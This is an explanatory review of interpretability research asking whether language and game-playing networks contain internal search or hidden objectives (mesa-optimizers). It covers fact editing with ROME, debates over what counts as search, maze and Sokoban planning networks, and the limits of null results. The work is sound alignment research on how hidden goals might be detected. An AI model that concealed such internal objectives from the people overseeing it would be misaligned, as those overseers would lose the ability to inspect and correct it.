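Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing shows where information about the answer is present during a run, while editing shows where an intervention can change the answer. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so, which is close to what Meng and colleagues had conjectured about the middle layers. But they note that rearranging a transformer's layers usually does great damage, so it ought to matter where information enters the residual stream. Meng and colleagues had based their conjecture on a study that found rearranging layers does little damage.

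David Bau's group, which had also worked on ROME, accepted part of the criticism in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024). The researchers applied tracing and ROME to Mamba, a language model with neither attention heads nor MLP layers. Tracing found the same two places as in GPT, at the end of the subject and at the end of the prompt. ROME worked across a range of early and middle layers, as Hase and colleagues had found in transformers. But in two of the three matrices that the researchers edited, performance fell after about layer 43, close to the depth at which the traced effect moves from the subject to the end of the prompt. Tracing may therefore identify a broad region where edits work without identifying the best layer for a particular fact.

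Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, proposed an explanation for why edits succeed in so many places. In their clearest example, a small GPT-2 model has to choose between two names. Replacing the whole output of one MLP layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name, so the layer was not responsible for the choice. But replacing the layer's activations along a single, carefully chosen direction cut the right name's lead by 47%. This direction has two parts. One differs between prompts but has no effect on the layer's output, and the other affects the output but normally hardly varies. Replacing both together activates a pathway that is otherwise dormant.

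The researchers found similar directions for facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location. They also showed that, in a wide range of middle layers, a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to a patch along one direction. An edit could therefore succeed in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes whether such effects are illusions.

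Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion about editing a model's activations. They looked for the best possible edit at a given location and found that edits at random locations could change behaviour as effectively as retraining the full model. In their view, a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour.

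Knowing the mechanism can still help with editing. According to *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), edits to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were more robust when restricted to the components that look up a fact than when restricted to other places. The old answers were harder to bring back with a different prompt, and the models relearned them more slowly or not at all. The CounterFact tests do not measure this kind of robustness, so Hase and colleagues' result does not contradict this finding.

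### Recall in newer models

Later research suggests recall is less local than the 2022 proposal implied. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers a model needs to recall a fact. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed the representation of "Angela Merkel" through only some layers and gave the skipped layers activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still predicted "German", it did not need the skipped layers for that fact.

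They tested 2,000 prompts each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Almost every fact needed several layers, which were often not adjacent. When the researchers extended the search into deeper layers, they found a second set of layers that also produced the right answer for more than 80% of the facts. They propose that an edit works by interrupting a step the model needs for recall, wherever the fact is stored. This would explain the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. It is unclear whether the models ever use these alternative routes when nobody interferes with them.

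The type of layer most important for recall also differs between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that blocking early MLP layers disrupted recall most in GPT-style models, whereas blocking early attention layers did in most Qwen models. The location of recall seems more stable. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token are also important in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Edits to those models worked when the new answer was a single token but got worse with longer answers, until the researchers changed how they computed the edit.

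Side effects remain a problem when editors change many facts. According to the LessWrong post, ROME could make only about ten edits before the model's performance declined. Its successor MEMIT spreads each change over several layers and can make thousands. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) notes that MEMIT has no term that explicitly limits damage to what the model already gets right. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) tries to reduce interference by making the target vectors sparse, so that different edits overlap less. Overlap does harm because every edit also changes the values of keys that resemble the edited one, as the two-dimensional example shows.

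### From facts to goals

The studies of factual recall answer the first two of the four questions about hidden optimizers. The model has information about a subject's properties at the end of the subject's name, and it uses that information to produce the answer. The mechanism doesn't appear to compare alternatives. An MLP layer adds up stored vectors, weighted by how strongly the input activates their keys, without computing the consequences of different answers. This is consistent with the view that a language model stores knowledge but has no aims.

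An agent would also need a store of facts, so finding one in GPT is no evidence against agency. A chess program with a library of memorized openings looks up its first few moves and searches for the rest, so a study of only those first moves would find the library and miss the search. The evidence from Meng and colleagues is limited in the same way, because they chose prompts that GPT-2 XL could complete with a known fact and measured the probability of the next token. Planning would not help the model produce "Seattle", so the experiment could not have revealed planning even if the model does plan in other texts.

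Causal tracing also has a limit found in other patching experiments. It adds noise only to the subject, so it would not detect a procedure that works the same way for every subject.

ROME nevertheless raised the hope that researchers could edit a model's goal as they had edited its facts. The LessWrong post says its study of ROME began partly in the hope that future editing methods could change the criterion of a model's internal search, but it concludes that existing techniques were "much too finicky".

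Facts have several features that make them easy to edit, and a goal might lack all of them. A fact about the Space Needle has a name that triggers it, a position in the text where the model looks it up, and a one-word answer that shows whether the edit worked. A standing objective would operate in contexts with little in common, so there may be no particular word to use as its key. Changing how a model completes "My goal is to" could alter what it writes about its goals without altering any criterion it uses to choose between options. If a goal edit depended on wording as much as the Eiffel Tower edit did, the old goal would remain active when prompts were worded differently.

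A goal could also be easier to edit than a fact. Reversing the sign of a chess engine's evaluation function, for example, makes it choose losing moves. If a language model had a search procedure that read its criterion from one place, a single change there might affect everything the model does. ROME's success is not evidence for or against such a design. Researchers would first have to find the search procedure, and a successful edit would not be enough to show that they had, since edits can change a model's behaviour from places that normally play no part in it.

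## The attempt to find internal search in transformers

The studies of copying, board positions and stored facts did not set out to find a search procedure. In *Searching for Search* (November 2022), Nicholas Kees Dupuis and janus (a pseudonym), two researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, discussed what search inside a transformer might look like and which experiments could reveal it. They wrote that they ended up confused about the question itself.

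The post by Kees Dupuis and janus reports no detection of search, but it isn't a negative result either, because it describes no experiment of its own. At the end of 2022, nobody had found search in a model trained on ordinary text. That may be because the models don't search, or because nobody had run a test that would have caught it, and Dupuis and janus gave reasons to think that an adequate test did not yet exist. The claim that search is absent therefore needs separate support, which in 2022 came mostly from arguments about what a transformer can compute and what training favours.

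### What counts as search

Monte Carlo tree search and A* are uncontroversial examples of search. Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use, repeatedly extends a tree of possible moves in the directions that look most promising. A* finds routes by first extending the partial routes with the smallest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. Both algorithms generate candidates, evaluate them and use the evaluations to decide where to look next. People disagree about whether natural selection and gradient descent also count as search.

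Kees Dupuis and janus start from a more general idea of search, as a process that begins with a large space of possible answers and ends with one that meets some criterion. If there are 2^N possible answers, the search has done N bits of optimization, so picking one plan out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. They then ask where these bits come from, since checking candidates one by one is only one possible source.

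Two other writers had already disagreed about what "search" means in August 2022. Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, used the word for a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best. He counted a process as more search-like the more candidates it considers, and gave a thermostat as an example of something that doesn't search. John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, defined general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that solves it, however it arrives at the plan.

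The same network can count as doing search under one of these definitions but not another. Vendrov objected that Wentworth's description would include Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves a set of linear equations directly without trying any possible solutions. He thought it strange to call this search. Another commenter said the description seemed to cover every way of solving a problem, even lookup tables. Wentworth answered that it excludes methods that work for only a few problems. Vendrov also would not call a network very search-like if it took five steps of gradient descent and then acted, because whatever set up the starting point and the error signal would already have solved most of the problem. By that standard, even clear gradient descent inside a forward pass, like that reported by von Oswald's group for regression problems, would be weak evidence of search.

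### How a search could escape detection

Suppose a network does search. Kees Dupuis and janus give several reasons why researchers might look straight at it and not recognize it.

The network might search over compressed concepts. Strong chess players remember positions from real games better than novices do because they see familiar groups of pieces as units, and the advantage disappears when the pieces are placed randomly. They also use concepts that apply anywhere on the board, such as a pin (a piece that cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it). A network with similar concepts could consider "pin the knight" as a candidate without representing any particular sequence of moves. The more compressed a representation is, the fewer regularities distinguish it from noise, so an efficient search would be harder to detect than an inefficient one.

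A model might also search over constraints instead of answers. A chess player can look for threats first, since any good plan has to deal with them. In Wentworth's example, someone with a full calendar plans a grocery trip without listing and comparing complete trips. They look for a free hour, pick a shop near where they will be, and make sure to go home afterwards because of the frozen food.

One procedure solves a maze without loops by blocking off every dead end except the start and the target. This creates new dead ends, which it also blocks, until there are none left to block. The remaining squares form the only route. Each round can block all the current dead ends at once, which would suit a network that works in layers. But the procedure never represents a wrong route, so an experiment designed to find rejected routes in the activations would find nothing. It is not search by Vendrov's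 definition, because it evaluates no candidate routes. It might be search by Wentworth's definition, at least within mazes, because it works for any start and target.

Researchers don't know what form the target of a search would take in a trained network. In Monte Carlo tree search the target is an evaluation function, and in A* it is a location from which the program estimates distances. In a trained network it could be anything, and it might change from moment to moment as the network works on different subproblems. Kees Dupuis and janus argue that a search that handles many problems can't have one target built in, so some component has to supply the target, and researchers might be able to find that component separately.

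Experiments tend to test something narrower than the hypothesis behind them. A researcher who uses linear probes to find out whether a network proposes candidates is only testing whether it proposes them in a format that linear probes can read. If the probes fail, the network may still propose candidates in another format. Linear probes first missed the board in Othello-GPT this way, even though researchers knew exactly what an Othello board looks like. If the probes succeed, they may have found something that merely correlates with candidates.

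### Probing AlphaZero for king safety

Kees Dupuis and janus illustrate the problem of correlation with a study of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a hand-coded Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied this network without the tree search. Like a transformer, the network has a fixed number of layers that each add to the output of earlier layers, though it is not a transformer or a language model.

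The researchers wanted to know whether the network uses concepts that chess players would recognize. They took many of their concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, which scores features such as threats, mobility and king safety. For each concept, they trained sparse linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at every layer and at many points in the network's training. Each probe could use only a small share of a layer's 16,384 activations. As controls, they trained probes on the raw input and on random targets. Many concepts were easier to read from the trained network than from its input. For example, a probe halfway through the network's 20 blocks of layers accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score.

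Kees Dupuis and janus object that a probe for king safety might be detecting something else, such as the number of pieces on the board, which correlates strongly with king safety. McGrath and colleagues had raised the same concern themselves. Testing the probe on new positions does not help, because the two correlate there as well.

The usual remedy is to intervene, as Li and colleagues did by changing one disc in Othello-GPT's record of the board. Chess concepts are harder to change one at a time. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its king from an attacking piece. If the queen moves to avoid capture, the king is in check, so nobody can change "the queen can be captured" without also changing "the king is in check". Researchers could alter the network's activations directly, but its later computations might then make no sense. An Othello square was unusually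 easy to edit because it can be black or white whatever the other squares contain. A plan is probably more like king safety, and so harder to change separately.

The AlphaZero study also has a result more directly relevant to search. The probes could detect with high accuracy whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and their accuracy rose throughout the network. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network looks at least one move ahead without relying on the tree search. Training encourages this, since the network learns to match the move probabilities that the tree search produces after 800 simulations.

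This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from probes alone, and a threat of mate is a fact about the present position. A network could recognize it from patterns of attacked squares around the king, much as Othello-GPT recognizes legal moves, without working through the opponent's replies and comparing them. For some concepts, including threats in general, the probes did best in an early layer and much worse later, so the network may compute intermediate results, use them, and then discard them or store them in another form. The candidates in a search might be just as short-lived, in which case a study of the last layers would miss them.

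### How much search fits in one forward pass

The best-known argument against search in transformers is that there isn't room for it. Suppose each player in a game always has 30 legal moves. Looking one move ahead means considering 30 positions, looking two moves ahead (one by each player) means considering 900, and looking d moves ahead means considering 30^d.

Vendrov describes the budget of a deep network, in round numbers, as 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. This is how that memory would divide among the positions at each depth:

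| Moves ahead | Positions | Memory per position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | about 27,000 bits |
| 2 | 900 | about 890 bits |
| 3 | 27,000 | about 30 bits |
| 4 | 810,000 | about 1 bit |
| 6 | 729,000,000 | about 0.001 bits |

At a depth of four moves, the network couldn't store even a rough score for each position. A conventional chess program avoids this problem by following one line of play at a time and reusing the same memory for the next. That method takes a great many sequential steps, and a transformer has too few layers to carry them out in one forward pass.

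This rules out exhaustive search but not selective search. If the network could immediately identify the three moves worth considering in each position, looking six moves ahead would leave 3^6 = 729 positions, with about 1,100 bits for each. Most of the narrowing would then happen before the network compared any options. Cutting 729 million lines of play to 729 is a reduction by a factor of a million, or about 20 bits, while choosing the best of the remaining 729 takes fewer than 10. Whether such a network is searching or just guessing very well is partly a matter of taste.

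Kees Dupuis and janus add that a transformer cannot reuse its weights from one layer to the next. A chess program, by contrast, calls the same evaluation function millions of times. In a transformer, a function that layer 10 computes isn't available to layer 20 unless training has produced a second copy there. Having to learn each copy separately makes procedures that repeat a step many times hard to learn, especially recursive ones. Recurrent networks, an older design, don't have this problem because they apply the same weights repeatedly. Each transformer layer does apply the same weights at every token position, though, so it could in principle assess several candidates side by side.

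The logit lens also provided a little evidence about how transformers use their layers. This technique converts the residual stream after each layer into scores for the next token, as if that layer were the last. It seems to show that transformers often reach plausible answers early and refine them in the remaining layers. Kees Dupuis and janus infer that a transformer's search might move back and forth, using a first guess to identify constraints and the constraints to improve the guess. They acknowledge that the network might equally be a big collection of heuristics containing nothing that anyone would call search.

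### Whether training favours search

Even if some search fits in a transformer, training may not produce it. The main argument that it would, from Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper, is about compression. A book of good chess openings is long, but a short program that works out the consequences of moves could in principle recommend the same ones. If training is biased toward simple solutions, it should be more likely to produce the program than the book.

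Vendrov replies that this confuses two kinds of simplicity. The short program is simple in that its description is short, regardless of how long it takes to run. Human programmers favour short descriptions because their time costs more than the computer's, so they tend to imagine a search when they imagine a solution to a hard problem. In a neural network, the architecture fixes the amount of computation and memory in advance, and gradient descent looks for the weights that do best within those limits. The network can't use the same capacity both to compare candidates and to improve its direct responses. Vendrov expects the result to look more like a diffuse bundle of heuristics than a search.

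He doesn't extend the claim to goal-directed behaviour in general, since a thermostat acts on the difference between the actual and desired temperatures without searching. He also grants that training might produce search where shortcuts don't work, such as in randomized mazes.

Wentworth thinks people who doubt search are picturing an inefficient kind, in which a system proposes complete plans more or less at random and discards the bad ones. Better methods use heuristics, and one general way to produce a heuristic is to ignore some of the constraints. In a maze without walls, for example, the shortest route is a straight line, and the length of that line helps decide which passages to try first in the real maze. This heuristic works for any start and target, so a network that learned it could use it for many problems.

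The argument from reuse is stronger than the argument from compression alone. A network can memorize responses to a single task, but if it faces thousands of tasks in the same world, it may do better with one procedure that takes the task as an input. Search also breaks problems into smaller ones of the same kind. For example, planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle can start with planning a drive to Sacramento by the same method. Wentworth concludes that training should favour a search procedure that accepts many different targets.

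Vendrov wrote that the argument about general heuristics had made him substantially more inclined to expect something like A* inside trained networks, despite the computation it requires. He did not accept that the argument about subproblems applied to transformers, because he thought only a recurrent network could call the same procedure repeatedly. His objection seems right for a single forward pass, but less convincing for a model that writes out its reasoning.

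Wentworth and Vendrov still disagreed about compression. Wentworth argued that a solution that needs fewer parameters leaves the others free to vary, so it fills more of the space of possible networks and training is more likely to find it. As Vendrov understood it, training favours small weights rather than short descriptions. He added that if GPT-3 had a short description, researchers should be able to shrink it to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but performance collapsed after shrinking it by about half. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, thought halving was already a lot, and that a preference for small weights might turn out to be nearly the same as a preference for short descriptions. Vendrov agreed that his view depended on whether it was. Nobody in the exchange had measured which kind of solution training favours when both are available.

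The best argument that a next-token predictor would learn internal search is that human text is varied, which favours a procedure that works for many tasks. The best argument against it is that the model has a fixed amount of computation per token, which favours quick responses. Neither argument establishes which effect is stronger, so in 2022 the claim that search is absent was a reasonable guess rather than a finding.

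### A gradual mixture of heuristics

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from the Winter 2022 cohort of a training programme for AI safety researchers, appeared after *Searching for Search* and takes a position between the two sides. Its main analogy is a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster has no time to search a tree of moves and relies on heuristics shaped by years of such searches. AlphaZero's network, which learns to match the results of a tree search, fits this description almost literally.

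According to the post, a transformer's internal optimization will look like a messy stack of heuristics with parts of search mixed in. Attention narrows a large set of options, MLP layers compute something about those that remain, and the residual stream carries the result to later layers, which continue the process. A separate search module is unlikely because it would waste space by repeating the same operation in layer after layer. Internal optimization would therefore increase gradually, with GPT-2 doing a little, GPT-3 somewhat more and GPT-4 more again, and there would be no clear point at which models start to contain an optimizer. This would give researchers time to study it before it became dangerous, but would also rule out a general test for whether a model was doing it.

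The post is unusual in this debate because it makes predictions, one of which concerns the knapsack problem. Someone has a bag that can hold a certain weight and must choose the most valuable set of items that fits. Suppose the limit is 4 kg and there are three items, one of 3 kg worth 5 and two of 2 kg worth 3 each. An obvious heuristic is to take the item with the most value per kilogram first. That is the 3 kg item, after which nothing else fits, so the total is 5. The best choice is the two lighter items, worth 6. An exact method called dynamic programming finds it by going through the items one at a time and updating a table of the best value for every weight limit up to 4 kg:

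| Items considered | 1 kg | 2 kg | 3 kg | 4 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kg item | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Plus one 2 kg item | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Plus the other 2 kg item | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that a network trained on such problems will learn heuristics that share some features with this method and the recursive alternative, rather than rediscover either one. It makes the same prediction for networks trained on mazes or chess. It also predicts that GPT-3 does not call an internal optimizer when playing chess, and that GPT-3 uses different circuits for chess and Go, although one search algorithm could in theory handle both.

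The knapsack prediction is the easiest to refute because each row of the table follows from the previous one by a fixed rule, so researchers would know what to look for. One commenter expected a network to learn the exact method if it had enough layers. One author replied that this result would change their view quite a bit, and that they had already trained small networks on such problems but had not yet found time to interpret them. The other predictions are harder to refute because a "mixture of heuristics with aspects of search" could describe almost anything short of a textbook algorithm.

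The regression networks described earlier are hard to reconcile with the post's claim that networks won't apply the same procedure repeatedly, since a network that takes a gradient step in each layer does this. A commenter raised the point, citing papers by von Oswald's and Akyürek's groups among others, and one of the post's authors replied that the evidence for literal gradient descent was not very conclusive. That was fair for deeper networks, but the single-layer results do show that training can produce at least one step of a clean algorithm when the task rewards it.

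### Transformers trained on mazes

Kees Dupuis and janus had suggested training transformers on tasks that seem to require search, such as mazes, and looking inside them. Michael Ivanitskiy, who had commented on a draft of their post, led a project that did this. Mazes were a good choice because Vendrov had named randomized mazes as a task where search might appear, while *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted heuristics instead.

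In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) wrote each maze as text. The prompt lists the open connections between neighbouring squares in random order, then gives the start and the target, and the network continues with the shortest path, one square per token. As in Othello-GPT, each square has its own token, and only the list of connections shows which squares are close together. The researchers focused on two networks they had trained by next-token prediction, one with 1.2 million parameters trained on mazes without forks, and one with 9.6 million trained on mazes where it had to choose between branches.

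On new 6-by-6 mazes with forks and no loops, the larger network produced exactly the right path 82.4% of the time. It ended at the target in 99.2% of the mazes, but only 84.0% of its paths respected the walls. In roughly 15% of the mazes, it reached the target by going through a wall, sometimes after walking into a dead end. A procedure that considers only legal routes would not be expected to do this. The behavior looks more like the result of several learned tendencies, such as following open passages and finishing at the target, that usually agree but sometimes conflict.

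The first step was the hardest. The larger network got it right 86.7% of the time, compared with 99.2% for a randomly chosen step in the middle of a correct path, where there is often only one way forward. The right first step can depend on the whole route. Squares in such a maze have just under two open sides on average, so a random legal step from a random square would be right more than half the time, which makes 86.7% less impressive than it sounds. The network still clearly did better than that, so it must have computed something about the route before taking the first step, whether by comparing branches, filling in dead ends or using a rule of thumb about direction.

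Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a map of the maze inside the larger network. Linear probes could reconstruct the maze's walls from the activations at a single position, the marker just before the path begins, and they worked best after the second layer. During training, the network's ability to solve new mazes improved at about the same time as the map became readable. In the smaller network, the researchers found attention heads, which they call adjacency heads, that attend mostly to squares one step away along an open passage. This is what a network would need to follow a corridor.

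These results were correlational, and the researchers left interventions for later work. A follow-up, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that the networks' internal models of the maze causally affect what the networks do.

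The maze project got about as far as the Othello research. It established that the networks have a map of the maze and, later, that they use it. A search would use such a map, but so would a rule of thumb. To show that a network compares routes, researchers would have to find two branches represented at the same fork, edit the activations to close a passage far along one of them, and see the network switch to the other. Even dead-end filling might pass this test, since closing the passage would turn that branch into a dead end. The paths through walls therefore fit the prediction that maze-solving networks use heuristics, but the results do not confirm it.

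### Doubts about the project itself

A follow-up to *Searching for Search*, mostly written in 2022 but published in February 2024, compares three methods: proposing and discarding candidates, gradient descent, and binary search, which halves the remaining options at each step. The methods differ in what they start from, what they keep track of and how they update it. Its attempt at a definition covering all three was so broad that it gave no guidance on what to look for in a network. A narrow definition would miss any search that works differently from the kind it describes.

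The draft had proposed looking for the parts of a search, such as generating, scoring or eliminating options, because each part is easier to define than the whole. By the time of publication, the author had become less enthusiastic even about that, and thought the whole project might be too conceptually confused to be worth pursuing. Part of the reason was that the payoff might be small. Researchers wanted to find search because it would lead them to the model's goal. But if a network's search is a series of heuristics for different subproblems, finding it may reveal many small, temporary targets and no overall objective.

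This is a good argument against building a general detector of search. It is weaker against studying one network on one task, where researchers can specify in advance what looking ahead would involve and test for it. From 2024 on, several groups reported evidence of planning in particular networks without first agreeing on what search is.

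## How much the failure to find search showed

At the end of 2022, researchers could explain only a small part of what a language model does, so the rest could have included a search procedure that nobody had found.

### The circuit for one kind of sentence

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gave one of the fullest explanations then available of a language model's behavior. It examined how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 144 attention heads, predicts the last word of sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. On sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. On a geometric average, that probability was about 35 times as high.

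A simple rule solves the task: find all the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found does roughly this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was. Induction heads do the same job with the help of previous-token heads.
2. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pick up this record and pass it on.
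3. Name-mover heads, also at the end, look back at the names. The record steers their attention away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Two further groups complete the circuit, which has 26 heads in seven groups. Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to limit the loss when the model is wrong. Backup name movers take over copying if the usual heads are missing.

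The researchers found these heads with path patching, a refinement of activation patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced what one head sends to one destination with what it sends there in a sentence with three unrelated names. They first looked for the heads that affect the output directly, then for the heads that affect those, and kept working backwards.

To test the explanation, the researchers kept the circuit and replaced the output of every other head with its average. The circuit alone gave the right name 87% of the lead, in logits, that the full model gave it. They also used the circuit to work out how to cause errors. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect.

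The circuit did poorly on a stricter test. If it includes everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should do the same damage to both. This held for random sets of heads and for whole groups. But when the researchers searched for the sets that would make the two differ most, they found differences of up to 87% of the original lead, so the circuit leaves out something important. It also doesn't explain the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the weights in GPT-2 small's layers. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but the model couldn't do the task when all of them were removed together.

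The circuit compares alternatives only in a loose sense. It starts with two names and eliminates the one that is repeated, without working out how the sentence would read with either name. That is why a second mention of Mary can lead it to the wrong name, although any reader can still tell who gets the milk. Wang and colleagues had explained most of one behaviour in one small model, and that behaviour needs no planning.

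### Why much of the network stayed unreadable

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022), Elhage and colleagues described one reason the rest was so hard to read. A network can represent more features (properties of its input) than it has neurons if the directions that represent them overlap. They called this superposition and showed that small networks learn it when only a few features are active at a time.

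Take two neurons and three features, with the directions

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

Reading a feature means taking the dot product of the activations with its direction and setting negative results to zero. If only A is active, the activations are (1, 0). A reads as 1, while B and C both give −0.5 and so read as 0, which is correct. If A and B are both active, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each read as 0.5. If all three are active, they cancel out and none can be read. So two neurons can handle three features as long as the features rarely occur together, as is the case for most things a text can be about.

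The drawback is that single neurons become ambiguous. In the example, the first neuron has the value −0.5 for both B and C, so its value doesn't distinguish them. In a language model, the same neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. A researcher examining neurons one at a time could therefore miss a feature for a planned word or for the score of an option. A probe could detect the feature, but only if someone had thought to look for it. Sparse autoencoders, which can find features that no one has specified in advance, came into use for language models only in 2023.

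### How much a null result should change one's mind

Suppose that if a model does search, the methods applied to it would reveal this with probability d. If it doesn't search, they will find nothing. A failure to find search then changes the odds of search as follows:

new odds = old odds × (1 − d).

Someone who starts at a probability of 50% ends up at (1 − d)/(2 − d). The probability falls only to 49% if d is 0.05, but to 17% if d is 0.8. These values of d are illustrative, because nobody has measured d for the methods of 2022.

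Repeating the attempt helps only if the attempts would miss search for different reasons. Ten independent studies with d = 0.05 would lower the probability to 37%. But if all ten would miss search for the same reason, such as using prompts that a model can complete without it, the nine studies after the first add nothing and the probability stays at 49%.

If language models did contain search, this research probably had a low chance of detecting it. The studies of copying, facts and names weren't designed to detect search, and the researchers who did think about detecting it could not agree on what to look for. This makes the failure to find search uninformative, but it doesn't make search any more likely. Research since 2024 has partly answered the question of whether there was any search to find.

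### Whether small language models prepare for later tokens

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, studied models of the same type and size as those of the earlier period. In such models, later positions in a text can use what earlier positions computed. A model might therefore do work at one token that doesn't help predict the next token but helps with later ones, which they call pre-caching. Under what they call the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to be useful at later positions too.

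Ordinary training encourages the computation at each position to help with predictions both there and at later positions. The gradient is a sum over pairs of positions i ≤ j, where each term reflects how the computation at position i affects the loss at position j. Wu and colleagues kept only the terms with i = j, which they call myopic training, so training did not reward computation for helping at later positions. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one shows how much pre-caching, or computing information in advance for later positions, reduces the loss.

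A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained from scratch had a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the ordinary model gave the right token about 13% more probability, on a geometric average. A model that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model still got about 94% of the benefit of context. The ordinary model also gave up very little performance on the next token to help predict later ones. A model that read the ordinary model's earlier activations, but could use all its own computation for the next token, had a loss only 0.02 lower.

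Transformers can learn to compute values in advance, or pre-cache, when a task requires it. Wu and colleagues showed this with a numerical task that a two-layer network could do well only by pre-caching. A network trained in the ordinary way solved it almost perfectly, while one trained myopically did little better than always answering zero. They also tested Pythia language models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models and was no longer negligible in the largest.

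This is evidence that models the size of GPT-2 small do little preparation for later words that worsens their prediction of the next one, but it is weaker evidence about planning than the paper's title suggests. Suppose a poet has chosen "rabbit" as the last word of a line. The words before it will lead up to a rabbit, so a model that guesses the rhyme early will also predict the next word better. Myopic training rewards that guess, so a myopic model could learn to make it. The measure is also an average, like Olsson and colleagues' score, so a rare but important plan would barely affect it. The experiment did not test whether the model represents a future word, compares alternatives or has a standing objective.

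### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

Game-playing networks are easier to test because the researcher knows what a plan would consist of. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the transformer inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, without the engine's usual tree search. This transformer treats each square as a token. If it looks ahead, the token for the square of a good later move should affect the move it chooses now.

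Patching confirmed this in positions where the best line of play depends on such a move. Some attention heads also carried information from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier ones, and a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions with a single best line. So the network represents a future move and uses it. But the evidence concerns the line the network chooses, and doesn't show that the network computes the lines it rejects and compares them.

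Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, made more progress with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. They used reinforcement learning to train a small recurrent network with 1.29 million parameters, which applies the same three layers three times before each move.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish a plan, a sequence of intended actions, from a search, which evaluates many plans and picks the best. They used probes that predict which way each box will move to find a plan in the network, and changing the activations along the probes' directions changed what the network did. The network's behaviour also suggested search. When the researchers made it wait six steps before its first move, it solved an extra 4.7% of levels. It sometimes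 walked in circles at the start of a level, and forcing it to wait first removed about 75% of these early detours, so it may have been using them to gain time for computation.

But the researchers could not find two plans represented at once inside the network, or any mechanism for choosing between them. They concluded that the probes provided "very little evidence in favor of *search*".

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found much of what was missing in the same network (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025). They examined its individual channels rather than train probes. Each channel is a grid of activations laid over the board, and in many of them, a high value on a square means that a box will later leave that square in a particular direction. Deleting what 59 of these path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%.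 Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%.

The weights show that the network builds a plan by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. Two paths for the same box suppress each other, and the one with the higher activation remains. In a level with two equally good routes, both were visible at first, but one soon disappeared. When the researchers removed the connections through which the paths suppress each other, both remained.

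This is the best case so far of a trained network that represents alternatives and selects among them. Taufeeque and colleagues call it an agentic mesa-optimizer and argue that its activations work somewhat like scores for moves. They note that these scores leave out the small penalty that training imposed on every step. The network still tends to take the shorter route, because a shorter path connects box and target sooner. Its criterion is therefore partly in the scores and partly in how the paths grow, which is messier than the explicitly represented objective Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. The aim of getting boxes onto targets does persist across levels, so it is a standing objective within this one game.

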